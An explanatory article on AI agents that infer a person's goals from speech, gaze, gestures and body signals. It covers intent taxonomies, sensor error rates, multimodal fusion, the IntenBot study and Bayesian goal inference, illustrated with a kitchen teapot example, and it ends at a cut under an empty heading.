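# AI agents that infer a user's goals, emotional state and social situation from speech, gesture, gaze and body signals

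## Stating an outcome and leaving the agent to infer the rest

An AI agent is a program that takes actions toward a goal as well as answering questions. Some agents need only a short statement of what a person wants and work out the rest from the person's tone of voice, gaze, gestures and bodily reactions, from who else is in the room, and from what they have stored about that person. This evidence is multimodal, meaning it combines several kinds of signal, such as sound, images and sensor readings. The inferred intent is what the agent concludes the person wants beyond what they have said. Researchers and companies build such agents into household robots, camera glasses, watches and software that works through a person's apps.

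A user who says "I'd like tea when my sister gets here" states an outcome and leaves the agent to plan the actions and infer every unstated detail. When a user gives a command, such as "boil a litre of water", they have already done the planning and name the action they want.

*AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, by the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen (2023), describes three ways of using computers in their history. In the first, from about 1945, people submitted a whole job at once, often as a deck of punched cards, and collected the result the next morning. In the second, from about 1964, they gave one command at a time and looked at its effect before giving the next. Nielsen includes windows and icons in this second era because a click is still a command. In the third, outcome specification, a person tells the system what result they want and leaves the steps to it. Nielsen's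 example is a magazine cover with a cowboy in a space suit, which once took hundreds of Photoshop commands and now takes a sentence. The drawback is that people find it harder to fix a bad result when they did not choose the steps.

Nielsen also describes three ways to unlock a car. Turning a key is a command. Saying "I want the car to be unlocked" specifies an outcome. If the car unlocks when the driver pulls the handle, the driver does neither, because they would pull the handle anyway. An agent that reads gaze and posture combines the second and third methods. It takes a stated outcome and infers the details from behaviour that the person may never have meant as an instruction.

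Agents that infer what a user leaves unsaid could help people who struggle to describe what they want in writing. Nielsen thought it likely that half the population of rich countries cannot write well enough to get good results from a chatbot. He extrapolated this from literacy surveys and did not test people using chatbots, but the difficulty is real, because many wishes are easier to show than to write down.

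In the later essay *Intent by Discovery*, Nielsen drops the assumption that people arrive knowing what they want, and argues that they find out by reacting to alternatives, keeping what they like and exploring nearby options. In *DuetUI*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) saw this when they asked 12 people in their twenties to design software for planning a trip and for moving to a new city. All 12 began with a rough aim, looked at a first result and then revised what they were asking for. The sample was small, and both tasks were large and open-ended. The study therefore supports Nielsen on projects of that sort, but it is weaker evidence about small household requests, where people often know what they want and just don't say it.

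### A request at a kitchen counter

Someone wearing camera glasses stands at a kitchen counter, looks at a teapot and says "Can you get that ready?" to a household robot. To help, the robot has to recognize this as a request rather than a question about its abilities, use the person's gaze to work out that "that" means the teapot, and infer what getting it ready involves.

A robot asked to get "that" ready has to work out which object the speaker means, which could be the teapot or the tray of cups beside it. It also has to infer what "ready" means, since the speaker might want the teapot rinsed, warmed, filled with brewed tea or set out on the tray for guests. It needs some idea of urgency too, because a visitor might be at the door or not due until this evening. Finally, it has to decide whether to ask, which could interrupt a phone call, or to act on its best guess, which could waste a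 pot of tea. A common approach is to give each possible goal a probability and weigh the disruption of asking against the consequences of being wrong.

Current designs rely largely on two kinds of model. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. Given a frame from the glasses and the wearer's words, it might return "an empty blue teapot, lid off, next to a kettle". Picking up the teapot takes something like a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes images and an instruction and produces robot movements, such as where to move the arm next and when to close the gripper.

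A proactive agent may offer help or act without being asked. The term describes when an agent acts, not which model it runs. The robot in the example is responding to a request, but it would be proactive if it saw the wearer put out four cups and started the kettle unprompted.

Nielsen argues that a usable intent consists of the desired outcome, the constraints on acceptable behaviour, and a delegation boundary that defines what the system may do. "Plan my Chicago trip" is incomplete because it leaves out the budget, which meetings cannot move, and whether the agent may buy tickets or only prepare options. The kitchen request states only part of an outcome. It does not specify whether the robot may use the good china, or leave a kettle heating while it fetches milk from another room.

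### Six facets of intent

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what a request can leave open. It classifies the systems in 198 papers on human-computer interaction by six properties of intent, drawn from the philosophy of mind, action and meaning. "Intent" here means the condition that a person's wish places on what the system should bring about. The table applies this scheme to the teapot.

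| Facet | Question | Possible values | "Can you get that ready?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain | At what level does the person pitch the request? | Distal (an end state), proximal (a specific operation or setting), motor (the movements themselves) | Distal: a ready teapot, by whatever steps |
| Gap | What kind of detail is missing? | Underconstrained, underexpressed, indeterminate, or no gap | Differs from detail to detail |
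| Commitment | Has the person settled on this? | Desire or intention | Probably an intention; "tea would be nice" suggests a desire |
| Explicitness | Does the person state the result, or must the system infer it? | Explicit or implicit | Partly implicit, because of "ready" |
| Provenance | Who shapes the intent that the system acts on? | User, system or both | Both, once the robot picks the tea |
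| Temporal scope | How long does the system carry the intent forward? | Momentary, decaying or persistent | Momentary, unless the robot now readies the pot every afternoon |

Ram and colleagues classify "Make it bigger" as explicit, even though the system has to look at the screen to find out what "it" is, because they do not count working out a pronoun as inferring intent. By the same reasoning, a robot that follows the wearer's glance to the teapot has identified the object but still has to infer what the wearer wants done with it. Better gaze tracking helps the robot work out what "that" refers to, but helps much less with what "ready" means.

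Provenance, meaning who contributed what to an intent, is easy to confuse with initiative. A system can take the initiative by asking a clarifying question without shaping what the person wants, or it can shape the intent by silently filling in a default without appearing to take any initiative. Ram and colleagues warn that over many rounds of suggestion and acceptance, people can come to believe the system's idea was their own, and few of the systems they reviewed record each side's contributions.

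Almost none of the reviewed systems distinguish degrees of commitment. Most act on whatever the user communicates, whether it is a passing thought or a firm decision. The commitment facet rests on the philosopher Michael Bratman's argument that an intention is more than a strong desire. Desires compete with one another, whereas an intention settles what a person will do and is not easily reconsidered. Ignoring this difference would be a serious fault in an agent that reads behaviour. The agent might be nearly certain, and correct, that the wearer is thinking about tea when the wearer is only considering having some, and greater confidence in that inference would not make the wearer more committed. Ram and colleagues suggest that the agent offer a preview or a suggestion when the intent is likely but weakly held, and act when commitment is strong.

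The review covers writing, coding and design tools published between 2016 and August 2026 and excludes systems for monitoring and operational control. A pattern's frequency in these tools therefore doesn't indicate how common it is in household robots. The review's facets are more likely to apply to such robots because they come from general theories of intention and communication.

### Three kinds of gap

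The gap in the user's request is the facet that most directly affects how the agent should behave, because the right response to a missing detail depends on why it is missing.

Ram and colleagues call a detail *underconstrained* when any reasonable choice will do. For example, the wearer doesn't care which jug the robot uses to fill the kettle, and would find a question about it annoying. In such cases the agent should choose, carry on and make the choice easy to change. Sonora, a system that builds audio scenes from voice commands, gives each requested sound a default volume and position that the user can alter. Another option, suited to agents that observe someone over weeks, is to attach a confidence estimate to the guess and revise it as evidence accumulates.

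A detail is *underexpressed* when the person has a specific answer in mind and has not said it. For example, the wearer may want Darjeeling because the guest always drinks it, and think this too obvious to mention. Similarly, one of Xu and colleagues' participants asked for software with a way to bookmark posts and assumed it would include a way to delete bookmarks. A sensible default is unsuitable in these cases because it may differ from the answer the person has in mind. The systems in the review propose an interpretation for the user to confirm, offer a short list, ask a targeted question or accept an example. Gensors, which lets people define what a sensor should watch for, accepts example images from parents who know what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" but cannot spell out the criteria. Each method can fail; for instance, a short list may omit the right answer, or the person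 may not have an example to give.

A detail is *indeterminate* when the person has not decided it yet. The wearer may want tea for the guests without having thought about which tea, but would not be happy with just any tea. Asking "Which tea did you want?" requests an answer the wearer does not have. Offering options, for instance by holding up two tins, works better because the wearer can form a preference by reacting to them. This is Nielsen's discovery on a small scale. It also gives the agent considerable influence, because a different pair of tins might have produced a different preference.

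Confusing these cases leads to different errors. A robot that treats the guest's Darjeeling as a free choice serves the wrong tea without detecting that the choice mattered. When a person is undecided, a robot that assumes they have an unstated preference will infer one that doesn't exist, and may store it as a fact about them. The robot can't tell the cases apart from the sentence or the glance, and a single request can contain all of them: the jug, the guest's tea and whether to put out biscuits.

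Ram and colleagues found that most systems stick to one way of resolving uncertainty even as the user's needs change. These systems usually produce something and let the user react, even when the user already knew exactly what they wanted. Ram and colleagues attribute this partly to how easily generative software produces candidates. A household robot can't make four pots of tea as easily as software drafts four emails, because each pot takes time, water and tea. It therefore has to resolve more of the uncertainty before it starts.

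### Older systems with shorter lists

Computers inferred intent long before chatbots. In plan recognition, a program matches what someone says or does against a set of known plans. James Allen and Raymond Perrault described such a program in 1980 for a railway information desk. When asked what time a train leaves, it could also give the gate, because a person who asks that is probably trying to catch the train. In the same year Richard Bolt at MIT demonstrated "Put-That-There", in which a user moved shapes around a wall-sized display by speaking and pointing, and the system used the pointing to work out what "that" and "there" meant. In the 1990s Rosalind Picard named affective computing, in which researchers try to detect a user's emotional state from the face, voice and body. As Ram and colleagues point out, the designers of early intent recognisers fixed in advance the plans or actions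 that the program could recognise, so it could resolve an unclear request by choosing from a list. Current agents lack that advantage, because a user like the wearer in the teapot example can ask for anything, and there may be no finished answer to match.

### What was on sale in late 2026

Consumer agents had taken up outcome specification and proactive help by the end of 2026. They had taken up much less of the sensing.

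Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described its design as more proactive and long-running than a typical chatbot's. A person types or speaks a goal, and Muse makes a plan and carries it out using a web browser and the person's connected apps. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can make suggestions unprompted and act on details that someone mentioned only once, such as a friend's dietary restrictions when it helps with a dinner party. It draws these details from conversations and connected services. Meta's description doesn't mention gaze, emotion or body signals. Users set most of the limits on what Muse may do, for example by choosing whether it can only read their mail or also send it. Muse checks with them before sensitive actions such as a purchase.

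Muse reached the Apple Watch and watches that run Google's Wear OS in November (Diaz, 2026, *AI on your wrist?*). A watch can measure movement and pulse, but EconoTimes' *Meta Extends Muse AI Agent to Smartwatches With Voice and Text Access* (2026) lists only voice calls, text messages and dictation as ways to use Muse there. In contrast, PrISM-Observer, a research prototype in Ram and colleagues' review, uses a smartwatch to follow someone through a routine procedure and steps in when it detects a skipped or out-of-order step.

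In late September, Meta previewed Muse for its smart glasses, due "in the coming months". *Meta's Smart Glasses Are Getting Its 'Muse' AI Agent* (Heaney, 2026) reports that the wearer will say "Hey Muse" and make a request, such as for help buying a product they are looking at. A few days earlier, *Meta is working on making Muse its smart glasses assistant* (Siddiqui, 2026) described a leak that pointed to possible links with the fitness app Strava and with Health Connect, Android's shared store of health data. Muse would then receive any information about the wearer's body as records from other apps.

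The glasses already on sale ran an older assistant, Meta AI. They started at $299 and had a camera for hands-free photos and video. In an example from Meta, a wearer looks at some food and asks, "Hey Meta, is this a good source of fiber?" This is fairly close to the kitchen request, since the assistant uses a picture to work out what a spoken pronoun refers to, but the wearer still has to say a wake phrase and ask a direct question. In 2025 Meta said that it wanted an always-available assistant, but the continuous mode it offered then ran for only an hour or two. Its Ray-Ban Display glasses also come with a wristband that detects muscle signals, which the glasses treat as deliberate finger commands, much like clicks.

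Muse's rivals are taking a similar approach. OpenAI had started earlier with ChatGPT Pulse, which did research overnight or between conversations without a prompt, drawing on the user's chats, feedback and connected apps such as a calendar (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, 2025). In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Fidji Simo expected the assistant to be able to do more with each additional data stream that users connected. On 21 October 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet, an app in which its model Claude works as a proactive agent (Anthropic, 2026). In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor M.G. Siegler (2026) groups Muse and Duet with GrokBot, Copilot, OpenAI's Dots and a start-up's agent, Instinct. He describes services that monitor a person's inbox, calendar and to-do list, work out what to nudge them about and sometimes propose an action.

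Commercial assistants appear to infer far less from the body than research prototypes do. The companies' own descriptions of Muse and Pulse support this view, but the evidence for Dots, GrokBot, Copilot and Instinct is weaker because it comes from one investor's general description. The contrast is clearest with Sensible Agent, another prototype in Ram and colleagues' review. It uses a camera at the wearer's viewpoint and other sensors to decide what help to offer and how to deliver it, without waiting for a request.

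## How speech, gesture, gaze and body signals are measured and combined

When the person at the kitchen counter says "Can you get that ready?", a microphone records the words, a camera can track their hands, an eye tracker can detect their glance at the teapot, and a watch can measure their pulse. Each channel (one kind of signal from one kind of sensor) captures a different part of the request and has its own typical errors.

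People send some signals deliberately, such as words, and others involuntarily, such as heart rate. Gaze can be either. *Gazeify Then Voiceify* (2026) distinguishes intentional gaze, where someone looks at an object in order to act on it, from unintentional gaze, where a system tracks the eyes to infer attention or intent without the person being fully aware of it. An eye tracker may record the same movement in both cases. When the agent misreads a command, the person knows what to repeat, but when it acts on an idle glance, they may have no idea what it reacted to.

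| Channel | What it can show about intent | Typical error | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | The goal, conditions and order of steps | Misheard words; "that" left unresolved | Yes |
| Tone and pauses | Whether a sentence is a question, whether the speaker has finished | Lost when software keeps only the transcript | Partly |
| Hand gesture | Place, direction, extent | Hidden hands; rough pointing | Mostly |
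| Head movement | Yes or no, rough direction of attention | Ordinary movement taken as a command | Either |
| Gaze | Which object has the person's attention | Offset, dropouts, looking without wanting | Either |
| Muscle signals at the wrist | Finger and hand movements, even slight ones | Differences between people and band positions | Mostly |
| Heart rate, skin conductance | Arousal or stress | Many possible causes; movement | No |
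| EEG (voltages at the scalp) | Attention, expectation | Weak signal; needs fitting to each person | No |

### Speech

Smart glasses usually have several microphones. A sound reaches each one at a slightly different time and strength, so software can estimate its direction and favour the wearer's voice over others. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, a survey of 163 papers (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that transcribed the wearer more accurately but the other speaker less accurately when its speech recogniser received only the separated voices. This would be a drawback when an agent needs to understand the other speaker, such as a guest who says "no milk for me".

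Words express abstract goals and conditions better than any other channel, but they still leave some details unspecified, such as what "that" and "ready" mean in the kitchen request.

Tone covers pitch, loudness and speed. A rising pitch can help mark a question, and a long pause may mean the speaker has finished or is still searching for a word. An agent that passes only a transcript to its language model loses most of this information. Some systems also estimate emotion from the voice, a separate inference with its own errors.

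Noise and quiet speech make transcription harder. NasoVoce, one of the systems in Gao and colleagues' survey, adds a sensor that picks up vibrations at the nose. The audio and vibration signals complement each other in noisy places, although whispering weakens the vibrations.

### Hand and head gestures

Software uses a headset's cameras to estimate the positions of the fingers, works out which are extended, and follows a line along them to find what the person is pointing at. Gestures easily convey things that are tedious to put into words, such as where the cups should go or how much of the table to clear. The shape of the hand can also show how to grip something. Recognition is less reliable when the hand is out of view or badly lit. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) adds that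 differences between users and between cultures also make recognition harder.

Motion sensors in a glasses frame detect nods and turns of the head, but people also make these movements for other reasons. MagFace, which uses magnets in the frame's pads to detect facial gestures, let cyclists control calls and media, but the head movements they made to check traffic could also trigger commands. Gao and colleagues report that its designers reduced repeated commands by making the system wait until the wearer returned to a neutral state.

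### Gaze

Most eye trackers use small cameras that face the eye and locate the pupil. During calibration, the person looks at known points so the software can convert pupil position into gaze direction. The eyes alternate between fixations, in which they rest on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between spots. Fixations are better evidence of attention because the brain suppresses much of its visual input during a saccade.

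People tend to look at an object before their hand reaches it, because they need to see it to guide the hand and the eyes move far faster than an arm. Gaze can therefore provide early evidence of the referent, the object that a word or gesture picks out. But this evidence is brief, since the wearer's eyes may be on the kettle by the time their hand reaches the teapot.

*Eye Tracking Signal Quality Evaluation* (Chernysh, Shahriar and colleagues, 2026) measured gaze error on three headsets with the same 30 people. Participants rested their chins on a support and followed a sphere that jumped between 49 positions. The median error was 1.04° on the Meta Quest Pro, 1.50° on the HTC VIVE Pro Eye and 2.41° on the HTC VIVE Focus Vision. At two metres, those errors correspond to about 4, 5 and 8 centimetres. That is accurate enough to tell whether someone is looking at a teapot or a kettle, but may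 not be enough to tell which of two adjacent tins they are looking at.

Some errors were much larger than the medians. For the 5% of participants whom the Quest Pro tracked least well, one reading in 20 was off by about 6.7° or more, or 24 centimetres at two metres. On the VIVE Pro Eye, error rose by 0.70° in a later test with a darker background, though the design could not separate the effect of the background from that of time spent wearing the headset. Errors may be larger outside the laboratory, where there is no chin rest and the headset slips.

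An agent must also detect when gaze data are missing or invalid. Chernysh and colleagues found that the Quest Pro sometimes paused for as long as six seconds. When participants closed their eyes on instruction, it marked every sample as valid even though the recorded gaze moved by almost 10°. An agent using those readings could wrongly infer that a person whose eyes were closed had looked from one object to another.

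Ordinary camera glasses lack much of this hardware. Gao and colleagues compare 14 devices, almost all of which have a camera, microphones and motion sensors. The ones they name as having eye-tracking cameras are HoloLens 2, Magic Leap and Aria, which are bulkier or meant for research. Without an eye tracker, the agent has to estimate what the wearer is looking at from the direction of their head.

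### Looking without choosing

People look at many things they do not want to select. Researchers call this the Midas touch problem, which Robert Jacob described for eye-controlled interfaces in 1990. A common partial remedy is dwell selection, in which the system acts only after the user's eyes have rested on a target for a set time. This slows users down, and the system still selects things by mistake when they stop to read or think.

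Dastgheib and Pourmahdian (2026), in *The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing*, had 69 people select targets by holding a simulated gaze cursor on them for half a second or by clicking with a mouse. The simulation used no eye tracker. Participants moved the gaze cursor with a mouse, and software added the delay, jitter and jumps typical of gaze. The error rate was 19.1% with the gaze cursor and 1.8% with the mouse, and 99.2% of the gaze errors were unintended activations. Because the study simulated gaze and compared waiting with clicking, it is better evidence for the value of a separate confirming action than for the error rate of real gaze input.

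The usual solution is to select the target by gaze and trigger the action with a deliberate signal, such as a finger pinch or a spoken word. Saying "Hey Meta" is a deliberate trigger for a whole request. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some glasses save power by using a small chip to listen for the wake word while the main processor sleeps. Voice is useful when the user's hands are full. Pinching is quiet but tires the arm over long sessions. Its other weaknesses include ambiguous gestures and noisy hand tracking (*Eyes on Many*, 2026).

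Adding a trigger creates a timing problem because the user's eyes may have already left the target, or not yet reached it, when the fingers close. Collins, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Sticky and Magnetic*, tried a fix for each case. "Sticky" selection kept the target selected for 50 milliseconds after the eyes left it. "Magnetic" selection surrounded each target with a field that caught glances landing nearby.

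The analysis covered nine experienced users. The magnetic field saved many selections that would otherwise have failed, but the final error rate did not improve significantly because people began to pinch before their eyes had reached the target. They appeared to have learned that the system would compensate. With both fixes on, late pinches made up 47% of errors, up from 7% with neither. The sample is too small for precise estimates, but the change in behaviour points to a risk for any agent that tolerates imprecise input. On a crowded counter, a user who has learned to be less careful will sometimes get the wrong object.

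### Muscle signals at the wrist

Surface electromyography (EMG) uses electrodes on the skin to record the small voltages that muscles produce when they contract. An EMG wristband can pick up finger movements too small for a camera to detect, and it works in the dark or with the hand in a pocket. Meta (2025) stresses that such a wristband senses muscle activity, not brain signals.

The main obstacle has been that the same pinch produces different signals in different people, and even in the same person after they take the band off and put it back on. Anatomy, skin, posture and electrode position all affect the signal. In *Wrist2Finger* (2025), models trained for one user were accurate, but models trained across users transferred inconsistently. A short calibration helps, but people must perform set gestures before they can start.

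Kaifosh and Reardon (2025), in *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, dealt with this at Meta by collecting far more data. Their research wristband has 16 recording channels, and they trained its models on recordings from up to 6,627 people, depending on the task. In offline tests on people who were not in the training data, the models classified gestures and handwriting with more than 90% accuracy.

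They then had newcomers use the band live. In the gesture test, 24 people completed a median of 0.88 gestures a second, compared with 1.45 for a separate group using a game controller. The system detected the expected gesture 89% to 95% of the time, depending on the gesture, and some of the errors were people making the wrong movement. Another 20 people held their fingers together as if around a pen and wrote at 20.9 words a minute, compared with 25.1 for a separate group who handwrote similar phrases on a surface, also without a pen. Moving a cursor to a target took 1.51 seconds with the wristband and 0.68 with a trackpad. All participants finished every trial, although some needed coaching. A wristband can therefore work without individual calibration, but more slowly than the devices it would replace. Twenty minutes of a person's own data still improved handwriting recognition by 16%.

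These tests used deliberate commands, as does the wristband for Meta's display glasses. Muscle signals can also reveal intent without a deliberate command, because activity may start before a movement becomes visible. Lagomarsino and colleagues describe robots that use this to help early. A robot can infer from a tensed hand that the wearer is about to grip something, but not which object.

A wrist-worn device can also recognise gestures by measuring how the wrist's tissue conducts a small current. *EITWatch* (2026) recognised large hand gestures with 92.5% accuracy among 12 people, using models fitted to each person and tested within the same session. Pointing had the lowest accuracy, at 84%, mostly because the system confused it with a fist or a raised thumb. Even when the system recognises pointing correctly, it still needs the direction of the point to work out what "that" refers to.

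### Heart rate, skin conductance and EEG

A watch shines light into the skin and estimates heart rate from changes in blood volume. Electrodes can measure skin conductance, which rises with sweat. Lagomarsino and colleagues treat both as evidence of arousal and stress. However, the wearer's pulse might rise because guests are early or because the wearer has just climbed the stairs, and speaking or moving can disturb the sensor. For the teapot request, these signals could at most suggest urgency after other channels have been used to identify the object and the goal.

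EEG is more directly relevant to the Midas touch. In *Anticipation Before Action* (Chiossi, Imamaliyev and colleagues, 2026), 28 people wearing a mixed-reality headset looked at icons for 750 milliseconds, sometimes to select them and sometimes only to observe. Eye behaviour was meant to be the same in both cases. Models trained separately for each person used EEG to tell selecting from observing with 75% to 97% accuracy, depending on the person.

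The models may not have detected intention itself. The slow brain signal that Chiossi and colleagues studied was strongest when people observed an icon and expected no response, and they interpret this as uncertainty about what would happen next. The brain signal of someone who wants the teapot but doubts that the robot has understood might therefore partly resemble an observer's. EEG also needs scalp electrodes and often a lengthy setup, so it remains a laboratory tool for this purpose.

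### Ways of combining channels

When a user glances at a teapot and says "Get that ready", a system needs the glance to tell that "that" means the teapot, and the words to tell that the glance was more than idle looking. Engineers combine channels in three main ways, which differ most when one channel is missing, arrives late or conflicts with another.

In late fusion, each channel has its own recogniser, and a later step merges their outputs. If the speech recogniser outputs "get that ready" and the gaze recogniser outputs "teapot, or possibly the tray", the merging step works out what "that" refers to, often by weighing the probability of each candidate. If the eye tracker fails, the speech recogniser keeps working, provided the tracker reports its failure. Matching late signals to earlier ones requires timestamps and a rule for how far back to look. GazeHandSync, for instance, detects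 a late pinch and matches it to the earlier fixation. When channels conflict, the outcome depends on the designer's rule or the weights, which makes mistakes fairly easy to trace. The drawback is that each recogniser chooses its output without information from the others and may discard a detail that would have resolved the ambiguity.

In **early fusion**, the system extracts measurements from every channel and trains one model on all of them. The model can then learn patterns that no single channel contains. In the speech system that transcribed the wearer well and the partner badly, combining the separated voices with direction-filtered audio and training the parts jointly improved recognition overall. A study cited by Chiossi and colleagues combined EEG with eye tracking and distinguished looks at a search target from other looks with over 80% accuracy, even across users.

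A joint model is more fragile when a channel drops out, because it is built to use every input. Developers have to substitute a value for the missing input or train the model with channels randomly removed. A delay in one channel can make the model pair the word "that" with where the user looked after saying it. When channels conflict, the model tends to give more weight to the one that was more reliable in training, which may be the wrong choice for a wearer whose eyes the tracker follows poorly.

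A **single general-purpose model** can take in all the signals as tokens, which are small units of text, images or sound. Some designs feed in images directly, while others first describe each signal in words, such as "gaze: teapot, tray". With descriptions, a missing channel only removes a line, so the model doesn't need retraining. When signals conflict, the model can also use general knowledge, such as that people fill teapots more often than trays. But it can use timing only if the input includes it. GazePointAR, which uses gaze, pointing and recent dialogue to work out what words like "this" refer to, captures a single moment, so it cannot resolve a reference to something the user saw earlier. Large models are also slow, and they may not follow a written rule about which channel to trust.

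### IntenBot: a test of casual input

*IntenBot* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tests how much imprecision a language model can handle, with the aim of letting people instruct a robot as they would a friend, using a few words and a rough gesture or glance. The user wears a Quest Pro headset and a ring with a button. Touching the button starts the voice recording, and pressing it captures the direction of the user's gaze and of any extended thumbs or index fingers. Software transcribes the speech and lists the objects near each line of gaze or pointing. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) receives all this as text, along with a description of the rooms and their contents. It proposes nine instructions, ranked by likelihood, and the user confirms one.

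The prompt gives speech priority over gaze and pointing, which have equal weight. This helps when users look around while talking, but causes errors when the transcript is wrong and the user's gaze correctly indicates what they mean.

In the first study, 12 people sat in a virtual home with seven rooms and 95 objects and asked a robot to fetch or move things. They gave a full spoken command, a full command with added gestures and glances, or an incomplete command such as "Bring me that", completed by gaze or pointing. Liu and colleagues tried different tolerances afterwards and got the best results by counting every object within 14° of the gaze line and 11° of the pointing line. At two metres, 14° includes everything within half a metre of the line. Chernysh and colleagues measured a median error of about 1° with the same headset model, so most of the 14° probably allows for people not looking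 straight at the object they mean, rather than for tracker error.

Liu and colleagues reported a headline accuracy of 95.42%, but they counted an answer as correct if any of the nine suggestions matched, and they chose the tolerances using the same recordings on which they reported accuracy. Accuracy was 73.62% before they corrected the transcripts for mispronounced English and accepted cases where the model had split one task into several. Pronunciation accounted for 73.1% of the original errors, and all the participants were non-native speakers. Targets that fell outside the gaze and pointing ranges accounted for only 2.4%.

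Full spoken commands were more accurate than incomplete ones and took no longer. Six participants said they looked or pointed after speaking rather than while speaking. An agent that samples gaze only while the user says "that" would miss those gestures, which is one reason the ring lets users mark the moment themselves.

In the second study, another 12 people used the whole system in their own language, with translation, and could retry twice. The wide tolerances had included too many objects, so the system now gave priority to those within 2.8° of the gaze line and 8° of the pointing line, and treated the rest as less likely. Freely mixing speech, gaze and pointing was as fast and accurate as using voice alone, and people reported less mental effort. They also rated the mixed method better suited to use during a conversation. People trained to use one- or two-word commands needed more attempts,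 and several doubted that the robot would understand. Gaze and pointing alone did worse on the first attempt than the free mixture, but every method passed 90% by the second, and people aimed more carefully after a failure.

Speed was the clearest weakness. Users took about five seconds to give a command, or two for simple tasks, and then waited around 15 seconds for suggestions, by which time the person at the counter could have filled the kettle. By comparison, Dastgheib and Pourmahdian put the processing delay of a typical video eye tracker at 30 to 70 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on images of free-form gestures. It recognised drinking motions 73.3% of the time and fanning motions 90% of the time, but took over 40 seconds, so they left it out of the live system. A newer model might well be faster.

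## How an agent works out which goal a person has

In the kitchen, the sensors pick up the words "Can you get that ready?" and a glance at the teapot. The agent has to infer the person's goal from this evidence, and several goals fit. The person may want tea, or may want the pot moved so they can reach the coffee maker. A common way to rank the possible goals is to assume that the person is acting sensibly toward one of them, and to estimate how likely the observed behaviour would be under each.

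### Inverse planning

Planning starts from a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Inverse planning starts from the actions and works out which goal would explain them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, developed it as a mathematical account of how people understand one another's actions. It rests on Bayes' rule:

P(goal | evidence) ∝ P(goal) × P(evidence | goal)

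P(goal) is the prior, which is how likely the goal was before the agent had the evidence. P(evidence | goal) is the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the person had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". For each goal, the agent multiplies the prior by the likelihood, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The results are the posterior probabilities, which are how likely each goal is given the evidence.

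Baker and colleagues calculate the likelihood from a model of planning. Each move carries a penalty until the person reaches the goal, so a sensible person takes a short route. Real people sometimes take a longer one, so the model gives every available action some probability, in proportion to e^(β × value). An action's value is the negative of the total penalty expected from reaching the goal that way, and β sets how efficient the observer expects the person to be. Suppose one turning leads to the goal with a total penalty of 5 and another with a total penalty of 7. The first is about 55 times as likely as the second if β is 2, but less than three times as likely if β is 0.5. A detour is therefore strong evidence against a goal only if the person is usually efficient.

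In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes with three possible destinations. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each destination was. Some mazes had a solid wall, and others had a wall with a gap. When the dot went around a solid wall, participants rated destinations A and B about equally likely. When it took the same path around a wall with a gap, they rated B lower, because a dot heading for B would have taken the shortcut through the gap. The model reproduced this difference because it compares what the dot did with what it could have done.

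The version that best matched people's ratings in this experiment allowed the goal to change along the way. An agent that assumes a fixed goal has to treat every change of direction as noise, but a wearer who walks toward the kettle and then turns to the front door may have heard the doorbell and changed goals.

In these experiments, people judged the goals of dots moving through mazes. The experimenters supplied the list of possible goals, and movement was the only evidence. A kitchen agent has to work out the possible goals itself, and it also needs likelihoods for words and glances, which are harder to derive from how efficient a route is. However, *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) still uses the same basic calculation. It recognises goals using Bayes' rule, with a likelihood that favours efficient actions.

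### The teapot in numbers

Suppose the robot considers three possible goals: the wearer wants tea, wants coffee, or wants the robot to clear the counter. The numbers in the table are invented to show the arithmetic. A real agent might take its priors from its memory of the wearer's habits.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of the words | Likelihood of the gaze | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
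| Make tea | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.120 | 0.80 |
| Make coffee | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.16 |
| Clear the counter | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.006 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.150, and dividing each one by this total gives the posterior. The words are equally likely under tea and coffee, so they don't help the agent choose between those two goals. They mostly lower the probability of clearing the counter, because "get that ready" would be an odd way to ask for it. After the words alone, the probability is 0.59 for tea and 0.35 for coffee. The glance has the largest effect on the choice between tea and coffee, because a person who wants tea is three times as likely to look at the teapot as a person who wants coffee.

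Only the ratios between likelihoods affect the posterior, so it would be the same if the words had likelihoods of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. This helps designers, who may have little idea how often people say "Can you get that ready?" but can still judge that it fits tea and coffee equally well.

### Counting one glance twice

Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes that the words and the gaze are independent once the goal is fixed. If the wearer wants tea, for example, this means that knowing what they said gives no further clue to where they looked. This assumption is often false for evidence from two sensors.

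Suppose the robot also estimates that the wearer's head is pointing at the teapot, and multiplies the probabilities by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3 again. Tea rises to 0.92, coffee falls to 0.06 and clearing the counter falls to 0.02. But the head direction gives the robot no new information, because people usually turn their heads toward what they are looking at. Counting the same evidence a third time would raise tea to 0.97. An eye tracker takes many readings during a single glance, so software that treated each reading as separate evidence would soon be almost certain of whichever goal the glance favoured.

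To avoid double counting, the agent has to estimate how likely the head direction is given both the goal and the gaze. If the head always followed the eyes, that likelihood would be the same for every goal, and the probability of tea would stay at 0.80. Late fusion is especially prone to double counting when it simply multiplies the recognisers' outputs. A model trained on both channels together can learn from the data how much they overlap.

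### Missing goals and mistaken beliefs

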